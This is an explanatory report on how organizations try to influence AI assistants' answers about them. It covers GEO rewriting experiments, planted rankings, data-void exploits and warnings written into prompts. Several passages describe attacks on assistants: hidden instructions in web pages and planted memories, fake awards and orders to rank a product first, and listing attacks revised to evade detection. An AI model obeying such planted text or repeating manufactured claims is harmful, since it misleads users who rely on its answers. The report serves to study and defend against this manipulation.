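# How AI assistants should describe organizations that lobby for favorable portrayal

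## What organizations seek from AI assistants and how answers about them are made

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about named organizations, for example whether a builder is reliable, how a senator has voted, or what a hospital's safety record looks like. Here, *organization* means any company, politician, party, government body or institution that a user may ask about by name. Many organizations now try to influence the answers, as they have long tried to influence newspapers and search results. Their best-known method is *generative engine optimization* (GEO), shaping published content so that assistants retrieve or cite it, or name or recommend its subject. In *Explaining GEO*, Rijo (2026) traces the term to a November 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who tested how rewriting a web page changes its share of an answer. Organizations also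 hide text for assistants to read, buy advertising, and complain to or sue the companies that make the assistants.

A search engine returns a list of links, so the user can see who wrote each page and compare them. An assistant usually gives a single answer without showing most of the material behind it. How that answer is produced determines who can influence it and at which stages.

### From question to answer

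A user might type an ordinary question such as "Is Pellworth a good choice for a new boiler?" (Pellworth is an invented manufacturer.)

Part of an assistant's answer about Pellworth comes from the model's training, before the user types anything. The *developer* (the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic) trains it on a very large body of text. Whatever that text contained about Pellworth affects the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the assistant does not search the web, it relies only on what the model learned in training. Pellworth can influence training only early and indirectly, by publishing material that a developer may later collect. The computer scientist Nick Koudas, quoted in PPC Land's (2026) account of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that a model, like a human expert, is harder to sway the more it has absorbed about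 a subject. Answers about a boiler maker with three reviews are therefore easier to influence than answers about a car maker with decades of press coverage. The boiler maker's prospective customers also have less to check the answers against.

The next step is *retrieval*, in which an assistant searches for documents and reads them before answering. It rarely searches for the user's own words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, and may send more specific ones after looking at the results. In Google's version, called "query fan-out", the model generates several related queries at once. Rijo cites an analysis of 5 million such queries from April 2026, in which ChatGPT issued 2.1 queries per prompt and added the word "best" to about 15% of them, while Grok issued 6.8 per prompt.

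Query rewriting matters most when the user asks which boiler to buy without naming a firm. The consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan examined 27 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026 and found that in 21 of them the first search named a brand the user had never typed. Brands named in ChatGPT's queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The sample is small, and a brand that the model adds to its own query is probably already well known, so the gap does not show that naming a brand in the query causes its mention in the answer. The findings do suggest that a brand's reputation, acquired in training, influences what the assistant searches for.

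Outsiders have the most opportunity to influence an assistant's answers through retrieval. Pellworth can let the assistant's crawler in, rewrite its own pages, and seek praise on other sites. OpenAI requires sites to admit its OAI-Searchbot but doesn't guarantee them placement. Improving ordinary search rankings also helps. Google says its AI features rely on its core ranking systems, and PPC Land reports, citing court filings, that OpenAI buys scraped Google results.

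Some of the pages an assistant retrieves come from an *interested source*, which gains or loses by the portrayal: the organization itself, its agents or its rivals. An *independent source* has no stake in the portrayal and did its own checking. A blogger with no stake who copies out a press release is not independent, because the blogger has checked nothing. Much of the research on GEO also comes from interested sources. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) reports that about 78% of the citations in assistants' answers go to corporate websites. Kumar works for Ranqo, which sells brand tracking to marketers. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, reports in its *Generative Pulse* release that 84% of citations go to earned media, meaning coverage that an organization neither owns nor pays for. Some of the conflict may come from how each firm sorts pages,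 because Kumar's corporate category includes third-party pages from companies in the same line of business. Still, each vendor's figure favors the kind of work its customers do.

A page can also carry a *hidden instruction*: text in a page, link or file that addresses the assistant and that its author does not mean the user to see. Security researchers class this as a form of prompt injection, and AI developers have a rule against obeying it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, ranks instructions from root rules down through system, developer, user and guideline levels. Text from web pages ranks below all of these and has no authority unless a higher level grants it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's equivalent document, likewise tells the model to treat instructions inside search results as information, not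 commands. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, which, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it has since revised in December 2025 and August 2026.

These rules rank the authority behind commands, which doesn't help an assistant decide whether to believe a claim, such as a page's statement that Pellworth makes the highest-rated boiler in the country.

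Some assistants also use stored memories of the user when they search. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for good vegan ones. A memory that our user rents a small flat would usefully alter the boiler search in the same way. Pellworth ordinarily has no access to this memory. But if a hidden instruction on a web page got the assistant to save a note that the user trusts Pellworth, the note could bias later searches long after the user had forgotten the page.

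The user may also be asking through someone else's product. An *operator* is a business that builds a product on a developer's model and gives the model standing instructions, usually in a system prompt that precedes the conversation. (OpenAI calls this business the "developer" in its documents, which can be confusing.) The operator might be a price-comparison site, a retailer that stocks Pellworth, or Pellworth itself. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to follow even odd-looking restrictions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, and to assume that the user may not be able to see the operator's instructions. OpenAI also notes that users may be unaware of these instructions and that their goals may not match the operator's. An operator can therefore influence the answer more directly than someone who only publishes a web page, and advertising inside assistants opens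 another direct route. How far either may go depends on the developers' policies.

In the last step, the model writes the answer. No outsider takes part, but the earlier influences affect which facts the answer includes, which come first, and which adjectives describe the organization. Users can see little of this selection. According to Rijo, ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, so a user who opens every link will still miss most of what the search found. The number of visible sources also varies by product. Across 126 million US prompts, the marketing software company Semrush counted 15.4 sources per ChatGPT response and 3.3 per Gemini response. It also found that assistants often mention brands without citing any page for them.

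### Four things an organization may want

An organization trying to improve its portrayal may want a mention, first place in a ranking, a warm description, or the omission of criticism. Vendors tend to group these goals under "AI visibility", but they are worth distinguishing because an assistant can grant one and deny another, and because some do more harm than others.

Which of these matters most depends on the question. When the user asks whether Pellworth is a good choice, the answer will mention the company and usually won't rank it, so only the tone and the treatment of criticism are at stake. When the user asks for the best boiler, the mention and the rank matter most. The sources also vary with the question. Muck Rack found, as reported in MarTech Series, that an organization's own pages have the most influence on answers to direct factual questions about it, while answers to open-ended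 questions rely more on journalism and other earned coverage.

Kumar measures three of the four separately, using more than 100,000 responses about more than 100 brands from five assistants between March and May 2026. The *mention rate* is the share of prompts whose answer names the brand. On first measurement it was 73% for household names such as Nike, 44% for established mid-sized brands and 11% for small ones, on prompts that mostly left the brand's name out. *Average position* is the mean rank where the brand appears. The *sentiment score* is

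(positive answers + 0.5 × neutral answers) ÷ all answers that mention the brand × 100,

so that uniformly warm answers score 100 and uniformly negative ones 0. Sentiment proved far less stable than mention. Whether an assistant framed a brand positively or negatively flipped about 6.7 times as often as whether it named the brand at all.

Despite that instability, vendors sell services meant to make AI answers about a brand more favorable. *Yes, You Can Change AI's Opinion. Here's How* (Maynard, 2026) presents early client results from AnswerShare, a vendor that publishes a briefing about a brand for crawlers to read.

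Kumar has no measure for left-out criticism, and leaving it out raises the sentiment score. Suppose ten answers mention Pellworth. Four are positive, four are neutral, and two are negative because they report a safety recall. Neutral answers count half, so the score is (4 + 2) ÷ 10 × 100 = 60. If the two negative answers leave out the recall and become neutral, the score rises to 70, which looks like progress on a dashboard. But the buyer has lost the most important fact in the answer, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Undeserved warmth can at least make a reader suspicious, so silence about well-founded criticism is probably the most damaging of the four for the user.

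### Why the pressure is lopsided

The economists' phrase "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs" fits well here. Suppose a skewed answer leads 50,000 households to buy a boiler that is worth $20 less to each of them than the one they would otherwise have bought. Together they lose $1 million, but no household would spend an afternoon recovering its $20, and hardly any will learn that they lost it. Pellworth, however, can see its sales and can pay someone to ask assistants about it every day. According to Rijo, HubSpot sells a tool for this at $50 a month.

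The rewards look large enough to keep firms interested. PPC Land cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that by September 2025 chatbots were sending websites more than 230 million visits a month, three times as many as a year earlier. It also cites research by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, in which AI search accounted for 0.5% of visits but 12.1% of signups. Most such numbers come from companies that profit when clients believe them, so they are better evidence of the industry's sales claims than of what clients will earn.

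Rivals do push back, since they have a stake in the answer and money to spend on changing it. But they want a better portrayal of themselves or a worse one of Pellworth, so the competing efforts may not make the answer accurate. The people best able to correct it, such as reviewers and reporters who have tested boilers, gain very little by doing so.

According to Axios' *Nobody owns GEO*, Muck Rack surveyed 1,115 communications professionals between May 14 and June 12, 2026, and 73% called GEO at least somewhat important to their strategy. Yet 29% said nobody in their organization was responsible for it, while 24% named public relations and 11% named marketing leadership. *Long Hours, Fewer Reporter Responses, AI Optimization* (2026), an article from PRSA, the American public relations society, reports from the same survey that 55% were seeking coverage in high-authority publications in order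 to show up in AI answers. Half were producing more authoritative, data-driven content, and 39% did not measure GEO.

Muck Rack has a commercial interest in these findings. It offers a product, Generative Pulse, to help communications teams "understand and influence how AI platforms describe their brands", and a survey that finds this task important but without an owner or measurement helps market that product. "At least somewhat important" is also a low bar. The survey records what communicators believe and say they do, but not whether any of it works. Even so, the figures suggest a trade in its early days rather than a fringe activity. Most practitioners accept the goal, and many have yet to organize the work.

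### Informing and manipulating

Much of that work is harmless, and some of it helps users. If Pellworth unblocks a crawler, corrects an out-of-date warranty term or publishes its test certificates in readable form, the assistant can give a better answer. Aleyda Solis, who runs a search consultancy, complained that the Wall Street Journal's investigation had overlooked this. Solis wanted it to distinguish firms that deserve to appear in the answers they optimize for from firms that don't.

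The distinction is sound, but "deserve" leaves open who decides, and all of the agencies' clients presumably think they are deserving. A more workable distinction is between informing an assistant, by helping it find true and relevant facts, and manipulating it, by making it say what the facts don't support. The same technique can do either. For example, adding a statistic to a web page informs the assistant if the statistic is accurate and relevant, but manipulates it if someone made the statistic up.

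PPC Land describes a case that falls on the wrong side. First Page Sage, an optimization firm, places what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, usually ones owned by its other clients. Attaching the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica" to a client's name on various company blogs can be enough to make its hot tub the first answer for people with sciatica. The hot tub may be good, but ten sites that repeat a phrase by arrangement are one interested source, and an assistant that mistakes them for broad agreement will report a consensus that does not exist. In a more extreme case, Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) recounts how a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Hidden instructions also fall on the wrong side, since an order to praise Pellworth supplies no facts about it.

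Independent evidence can defeat such efforts. Another First Page Sage client wanted ChatGPT to say that it was not based in China, but major media had already covered its origins. "We can't fight against that," said the firm's chief executive, Evan Bailyn. Some people in the trade also doubt that special techniques add much. The founder of Lorelight, a tool for tracking AI visibility, closed it in October 2025 after concluding that the brands that did well had good content, a strong reputation and coverage in authoritative publications, and no trick specific to AI.

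An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true, so the line has to apply to the whole answer as well as to each sentence. The usual standard is *due weight*, which gives each view or fact space in proportion to its support in reliable independent sources. If a regulator has found a fault in Pellworth's boilers and only Pellworth disputes it, the answer should report the denial briefly. Giving the finding and the denial equal space would be *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as equal when the evidence for them is not. *Even-handedness* means applying the same standards of evidence, tone and candor to Pellworth as to its competitors, and it can properly lead to a favorable answer about one organization and an unfavorable one about another.

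What remains is to separate the influence of an organization's efforts from the influence of its conduct. The *lobbying effect* is the change in how favorably an assistant describes an organization that is caused by that organization's efforts and not by its record. If F stands for the favorability of the description, R for the record and E for the efforts, then

lobbying effect = F(R, E) − F(R, 0),

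that is, the description as it stands minus the description the same record would have earned with no effort at all. A positive value does not prove manipulation, because correcting an old error can raise F as well. Nor can anyone observe the second term directly. Pellworth's dashboard shows only the first, on one day and then on another, and between the two days the firm may have fixed its boilers or the developer may have changed the model. With sentiment as changeable as Kumar found it, a warmer answer this month may also be mere chance.

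## Rewriting web pages so that assistants cite and recommend them

Pellworth cannot see how an assistant would have described it without its efforts, but an experimenter can estimate this by holding the question and the competing pages fixed, rewriting one page, and having the model answer again. The boilers are the same in both runs, so any difference larger than chance comes from the rewriting. Most experiments on GEO work this way, and the later ones have produced much less favorable results for the trade than the one that made the field famous.

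### The first benchmark

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) built GEO-bench, a *benchmark*, or fixed set of test cases for comparing methods. Its 10,000 queries come from sources including search logs, Reddit, debate questions and essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford. About 80% of them are requests for information. For each query, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write an answer from the text of Google's top five results, citing them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again.

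"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine kinds of edit to web pages. Four added statistics, quotations, citations to credible sources, or more of the keywords in the query. The other five kept the content but made the text simpler, more fluent, more authoritative in tone, or richer in technical terms or unusual words.

A results page has ranks, but an answer mixes its sources together, so the authors needed a new measure of visibility. Their *position-adjusted word count* credits a page with the words of every sentence that cites it, and gives earlier sentences more weight:

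visibility of a page = (sum, over each sentence s that cites the page, of words in s × e^(−p/n)) ÷ words in the whole answer.

Here p is the sentence's position in the answer and n is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites two pages, each page is credited with half of the sentence's words. The scores are then rescaled so that those of an answer's source pages add up to 100.

Suppose an assistant answers a question about Pellworth in three sentences. The first has 20 words, praises the boiler's efficiency and cites Pellworth's own page. The second has 10 words on the warranty and cites both Pellworth and a consumer magazine. The third spends 30 words on a safety recall and cites only the magazine. The three weights are e^(−1/3) = 0.717, e^(−2/3) = 0.513 and e^(−1) = 0.368, so

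Pellworth's page = (20 × 0.717 + 5 × 0.513) ÷ 60 = 0.282,

the magazine = (5 × 0.513 + 30 × 0.368) ÷ 60 = 0.227.

After rescaling, Pellworth's page gets 55 points and the magazine gets 45. A plain word count would give them 42 and 58, so coming first is enough to put Pellworth's page ahead.

The formula measures only how much of the answer is based on a page and has no term for tone. If the magazine rewrote its page and the recall then filled the whole answer, the magazine's visibility would rise and Pellworth would look worse. A firm that edits its own page, however, can usually expect greater visibility to come with a favorable description.

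An unedited page averaged 19.3 points, close to the 20 it would get if five pages split the score equally. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2, a relative gain of 41%, which is the main source of the "up to 40%" figure that GEO vendors often repeat. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial assistant, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

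In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) points out that the 40% does not mean 40% more readers or a 40% better chance that an assistant will find the page. The experimenters gave the model all five pages, and even on Perplexity they uploaded the texts as files, so they tested only what the assistant did with pages it already had.

### Adding facts and sounding convincing

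Adding a statistic or quotation gives the model new information, while a more fluent or authoritative style changes only how the existing facts come across. This difference affects the quality of answers. If GEO works mainly by adding facts, it favors firms with a good record, because a rival cannot truthfully copy a good test result, but if it works mainly by improving style, it favors firms with better copywriters.

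The line between changing a page's wording and changing its information is not always sharp. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit by where it changes the page, what operation it performs and what cue it is meant to strengthen. Making a sentence sound more confident changes its wording, but it can also make the claim stronger, which changes the information. In one of Aggarwal's examples, a page on whether robots should replace workers gained 65.5% in visibility after the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase" in robotic involvement over a decade. The prompt behind such edits asks for compelling statistics and permits hypothetical data, according to *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gain from "adding statistics" therefore comes from invented figures.

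Two later teams repeated the nine edits on GEO-bench queries with newer models. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the edited page's average visibility, out of 100, beside the original results.

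| Edit | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | gpt-oss-120b (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.1 |
| Citations to sources | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 | 21.9 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 | 21.0 |
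| Unusual words | 20.5 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 18.1 | 20.5 |

The benefit of adding quotations shrank from 7.9 points to 3.6 and then to 1.9. The teams also used different rewriting models, and Wu's team used pages from a different collection, so the decline is not clean evidence that newer models are harder to influence. It is still a good reason not to plan around the 41% figure. Adding statistics had almost no effect with Gemini but helped more than any of the other eight edits with gpt-oss. Improving fluency, which adds no facts, helped every time. The experiments therefore do not show that adding facts to a web page reliably works better than polishing its prose.

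Changing the tone of a text works less well in shopping. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, collected 13,746 requests for product advice from a Reddit forum about durable goods and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, they rewrote one listing according to each of fifteen common rules of thumb and counted how many places it moved when a model ranked the ten again. They used five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. An advertising style lowered a listing by 1.8 places on average, and an authoritative tone lowered it by 0.6. The most successful rule, imitating the format of a model's own output, raised it by 0.14 of a place. Eleven of the fifteen rules did worse than a single sentence asking the rewriting model to make the listing rank higher.

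In Martinez's survey, topical relevance and a high place among the retrieved documents have more evidence behind them than facts or tone as ways to influence assistants. In one experiment it covers, by Wan and colleagues, models weighing conflicting documents followed the text that addressed the question most directly. They gave less weight to scientific references or a neutral tone, which a human reader would use as signs of credibility. Pellworth can apply this harmlessly enough, since a page titled "Which boiler suits a small flat?" should do well with people who ask that, but a page that is on topic can also do well when its content is wrong.

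### Letting a model find the rules

Wu and colleagues developed AutoGEO, a procedure that finds rewriting rules by comparing pages, whereas rules of thumb are guesses about what a model responds to. For each query, they took the two pages that differed most in visibility and had a language model explain the difference. They then used further model calls to condense each explanation into short insights, merge tens of thousands of these into candidate rules, and discard the vague ones. The remaining rules are mostly what a good editor would ask for, such as covering the whole topic, explaining causes, and giving clear recommendations or step-by-step instructions on shopping questions.

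Pages rewritten to these rules gained far more visibility than pages with any single edit. On research questions, their visibility rose from 20.2 to 43.8 points with Gemini, from 19.5 to 35.5 with GPT-4o mini, and from 20.2 to 30.5 with Claude 3 Haiku. The rules for different models overlapped by 79% to 84%, but those for shopping and for general questions overlapped by only 35% to 40%, so a firm selling products should not use rules derived from general questions. The paper also concludes that the rewrites did not make the answers worse. That holds for Gemini and GPT, but with Claude one measure of faithfulness to the sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0.

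Bagga and colleagues tried something similar with shopping. A model read the rankings from four engines and repeatedly revised the rewriting prompt. This improved 63 of 75 results across fifteen starting prompts and five engines. The prompts converged on similar instructions to match the buyer's likely wishes, make the text easy to scan, and keep the facts. But the gains were small, and using a newer model helped more than revising the prompt. With GPT-4.1 doing the rewriting, the best revised prompt moved a listing up by about 0.3 places on average, while GPT-5 moved it up by 0.56 with only the one-sentence request.

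The studies measure different things under different rules, so it is hard to say which method is best. Even the word-count formula varies. Sourirajan and colleagues divide the sentence's position by one less than the number of sentences, which would give Pellworth's page about 62 points in the example above instead of 55. A larger problem, according to Wen and colleagues, is that one method may be allowed to rewrite a whole page while another can only add a line at the end, so a method can score higher just because it was allowed to change more. In October 2026 they proposed a common standard that would require researchers to state which edits each test permits and report three results: the gain in visibility, the share of edits that kept to the rules, and how well the system still did what the user asked. Few visibility tests measure the last of these, which is the one a buyer cares about.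 Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the standard would improve anything.

### When rivals rewrite too

So far only one page changes, but Pellworth's competitors will change theirs too. The pages behind an answer share 100 points, so one page can gain only what the others lose.

When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the page it ranked first lost 30.3%. They took this as good news for small websites. It may be, but the edit would help a poor page in fifth place as readily as a good one that had been overlooked.

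Sourirajan and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, studied the competition directly. They varied how many of a page's four rivals were rewritten, from none to all four. With gpt-oss, an unedited page's visibility fell from 20.0 points to an average of 18.0 across these levels. When all four rivals were rewritten, a page with any single edit was less visible than if no page had been edited. As a remedy, they propose a small model that reads the competing pages and chooses among 32,768 combinations of fifteen edits. A page edited this way started at 32.6 points and lost only 11.4% of its visibility when all four rivals were rewritten.

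The trade-off was lower faithfulness to the original pages. The chosen rewrites scored 4.90 on a scale where the original text scored 8.29. The paper calls this expected and notes that the score measures distance from the original page, so a true addition lowers it as much as an invention does. That is fair, but a user who reads the assistant's answer can't tell true additions from inventions either. Each firm now has a reason to keep rewriting, because it falls behind if only its rivals do it. If they all do it, most of them end up roughly where they began, with pages that are further from their original text.

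An earlier test, C-SEO Bench, had similar results. Martinez reports that only 3 of its 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant improvement, and that the gains shrank as more competitors adopted the methods.

### From the laboratory to the live web

An assistant has to find a page before it can use it, and an edit that helps at one stage can hurt at the other. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the search step and covers 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting the body of a page to suit the model made the page about 9% less likely to be among the top twenty documents retrieved and 6% less likely to be cited. An experiment that skipped the search step and gave the model the page directly would have missed the loss.

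Kong and colleagues tested GEO methods on the web itself. They invented 80 brands and published six product pages for each, with identical specifications. One page kept its original text and the other five each used a different GEO method. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the pages and rank them. CORE, a method that appends text to a page and keeps revising it based on the resulting rankings, did best. Its pages ranked first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

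These results may not predict what would happen for Pellworth. The researchers had tuned CORE on ChatGPT's own rankings before the test. All five methods rewrote the customer reviews along with the product description, and an honest seller cannot rewrite reviews. The researchers also gave the assistants the links, so the test measured how they read live pages more than whether they could find them. The order of the links could matter more than the text. On Gemini, with all prices equal, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands when the researchers shuffled the links, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Any two of the assistants agreed on the best product for only 49% to 66% of brands.

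There is even less evidence about actual visitors. Martinez describes a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki of a website that had edited some of its pages for assistants. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold in total, but visits to the unedited pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimated that the edits multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo check could not rule out chance.

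### Which sources assistants use, and who starts ahead

Much of what an assistant reads about Pellworth comes from outside Pellworth's website. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen and Chen, 2025) compared assistants with Google across several industries and languages and found that the assistants had an "overwhelming bias" toward earned media over companies' own pages and social media. Google's results were more evenly mixed.

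Kumar found that 78% of citations went to corporate sites, but only a small share of those went to the brand's own site. Most went to other companies, whose pages may well review or rank the brand. Ranked "best-of" lists were the most cited format, with about 21% of citations. The two studies differ on how much weight independent journalism carries, but both find that a firm's own pages carry little. However well Pellworth rewrites those pages, they are only a small part of the evidence, which helps explain why some firms plant claims elsewhere.

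Fame also seems to matter a great deal. In Kumar's first-run data, household names appeared in 73% of relevant answers and small brands in 11%. Those figures come from Ranqo's own visibility-tracking product and cover the brands it tracks. Ranqo also generates the questions from each brand's category and keywords, so it decides which answers count as relevant. It turns the scores into letter grades, with 73% earning a B+ and 11% an F. Low grades could help Ranqo sell its product to prospective customers.

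The ordering is still believable. Martinez cites Sharma's study of 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when a user named them but brought them up in only 3.3% of the open questions where it might have. The study is a single preprint, but it illustrates that a model can recognize a small firm and still never mention it unprompted. Kumar found that mention rates stayed mostly flat when brands did nothing, but has not yet shown that following Ranqo's advice raises them. The paper proposes seven experiments to test whether it does.

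### A warning in the prompt

If style and invented figures can change a ranking, the developer of a shopping assistant might tell it to be suspicious of product listings. Bagga and colleagues tested this defense with a ranking prompt that told each model to move manipulative listings down and name the questionable ones. They wrote fourteen kinds of attack, including fabricated reviews, fake awards, hidden instructions to rank the product first, and hints that rival products disappoint, and tried each on 200 listings.

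Overt manipulation mostly backfired. The more often a model flagged a kind of attack, the worse the listing tended to rank. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most attacks, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama flagged fewer. In a further test, a model revised the attacks over six rounds, with instructions to rank well and avoid detection. One prompt initially asked for extreme superlatives and was flagged on every listing. After revision, it was flagged on fewer than 8%, and with GPT-5 as the judge, its effect went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52. But the revised prompt no longer asked for superlatives and, like the other successful ones, had drifted toward a neutral tone and careful, factual prose. The paper concludes that, under the warning, listings gain rank through better content and not through manipulation.

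The main results do not include the same attacks run without the warning, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the warning. Some models may resist without one. When Kong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the text of their invented products and asked it to rank them by relevance, it put the unedited version first more often than any other and ranked CORE last on average. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did the reverse with the live pages.

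A flag also records how a listing looks to the model, not whether it is true. An attacker who learns to write soberly can still falsely claim that a boiler uses 20% less gas. Bagga and colleagues had volunteers compare 100 rewrites with the original listings, and the average faithfulness score was 91 out of 100, but those rewrites came from an ordinary optimized prompt and not from the attacks.

In Kong's experiment, all 80 descriptions with added statistics contained numbers that the product specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok still ranked them above the honest originals on average (3.2 against 5.3 out of six on ChatGPT, where lower is better). The assistants had no instruction to look for manipulation, so the experiment does not show whether a warning would have helped. A separate program caught the unsupported numbers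 by comparing each description with the product's specifications, which an assistant cannot do if it has only the seller's page.

The setting was also narrow. One seller attacked at a time, among ten listings that the experimenters had already retrieved, and the outcome was a place in a ranking. The study did not ask a model to describe a senator or a hospital, where manipulation may consist of leaving something out, which gives the model no suspicious wording to flag. Martinez warns that a strict filter against promotional writing may also penalize small publishers who describe their products honestly, and a small firm's enthusiastic copy is easy to mistake for fraud. Bagga and colleagues call the warning a minimal baseline and do not recommend it as a complete defense. It takes a developer only a sentence or two to write, and is probably worth including to counter fake awards and orders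 to rank a product first.

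## Publishing claims where assistants will find them

An organization can also publish something new and wait for assistants to retrieve it, whereas experiments on rewriting mostly start with a page the assistant already has. Pellworth might post a list of the ten best boilers with its own in first place, recommend itself in a home-repair forum, or pay a firm to place articles on news and blogging sites. None of this requires a hidden instruction, because the planted text only has to pass for ordinary evidence. Its claims can reach people who would never visit Pellworth's website, in words that seem to come from someone else. How well this works depends largely on what other sources are available to the assistant.

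### Rankings that put their author first

In the best-known test, described in the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the reporter Thomas Germain used a personal website to publish a joke ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a nonexistent South Dakota championship. The others on the list were invented reporters and a few real ones who had agreed to appear. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above its search results) were all repeating the ranking.

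This was one page on one topic, so it shows that the trick can work but not how often. The topic also made the trick easier. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed no search interest in the topic. Nobody else had ranked hot-dog-eating journalists, whereas a ranking of boilers would have to compete with consumer magazines and trade reviewers.

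However, commercial rankings do reach assistants. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes a December 2025 study by Ahrefs, in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time when asked for recommendations. Ahrefs rated a third of those as low-authority sites. Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 cited posts had been updated that year. BGR concludes that recency mattered most, which doesn't follow unless the posts ChatGPT didn't cite were older.

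Hard Numbers, a marketing consultancy, found that 70% of the sources behind AI answers about British financial technology were companies recommending themselves, according to Compare the Cloud's *Competitors are quietly shaping what AI says about your brand*. For firms that store cryptocurrency, 30% of the top 20 sources were comparison pages by one of the firms being compared. Hard Numbers audits AI answers for clients, so it benefits if brands are worried. Its figures show which pages assistants used, but not how the answers would have read without them. Its co-founder, Paul Stollery, points out that readers will discount a brand's praise of itself on its own website, but the same praise can seem impartial when a chatbot repeats it.

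### Why gaps in coverage matter

When hardly anyone has written about a question, an assistant can still write an answer from the closest material it finds, and the user may never learn that the whole answer came from one obscure blog. Researchers call this lack of sources a *data void*, a term Golebiewski and boyd first applied to search engines.

Famous organizations have data voids too. Newspapers may have covered Pellworth for decades without reporting whether its newest valve works with hard water. If Pellworth coins a name for a feature, its own page may be the only place to find out which boilers have it.

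Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single planted page gets a false claim into an assistant's answers in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless false claims, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about them. They published one page for each claim, on sites that ranged from well established to almost unknown. After 25 days they put neutral, excited and skeptical versions of a question about each claim to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and collected 504 answers.

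The planted page influenced or appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The hosting site mattered most. Pages on the established site got into 78% of Gemini's answers, 52% of Sonar Pro's and 38% of ChatGPT's, while pages on the least-known sites got into none of 135 answers. Claims tied to recent news succeeded most often and conspiracy theories least often.

How the pages were written made no detectable difference. The team had identified five features, such as statistics and inline citations, that were associated with retrieval or citation in ChatGPT's searches. They gave all five to 46 of the pages and none to the other ten. The results rule out a doubling of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect. The standing of the site may therefore matter more in a void than the trade's advice on how to write pages.

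Asking skeptical questions gave users little protection. The planted page came up in 28% of answers to skeptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Answers that cited or used the page expressed some doubt 41% of the time after a skeptical question, compared with 16% after a neutral one. Overall, 73% of such answers gave no warning.

The 31% includes some less alarming answers, which cited the page with a warning or, in a few cases, only listed its link. The questions also mentioned the planted term or claim, so a user would need to have heard it already. A buyer who just asks for a good boiler would not run into one of these voids. Guerra and colleagues assume that the user has heard the term or claim, and companies can spread it through advertising.

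### How far planted articles reach

In a second study, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared invented subjects with one that people already discuss. They first recorded what ten Chinese and English-language AI search services cite. Some services relied heavily on a few sites, and many of the sites they cited accept posts from anyone. Of 22 publishing platforms the team tried to join, 15 had low or moderate barriers to both opening an account and posting.

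Liu and colleagues then published 27 articles on such platforms about three topics: an invented technical concept, an opinion on an existing technology debate, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, so the team could recognize its content even in an answer that did not cite it. Within a week, eight of the ten services had cited the articles on the invented concept. Only three had cited the opinion articles, and only three had cited the product articles.

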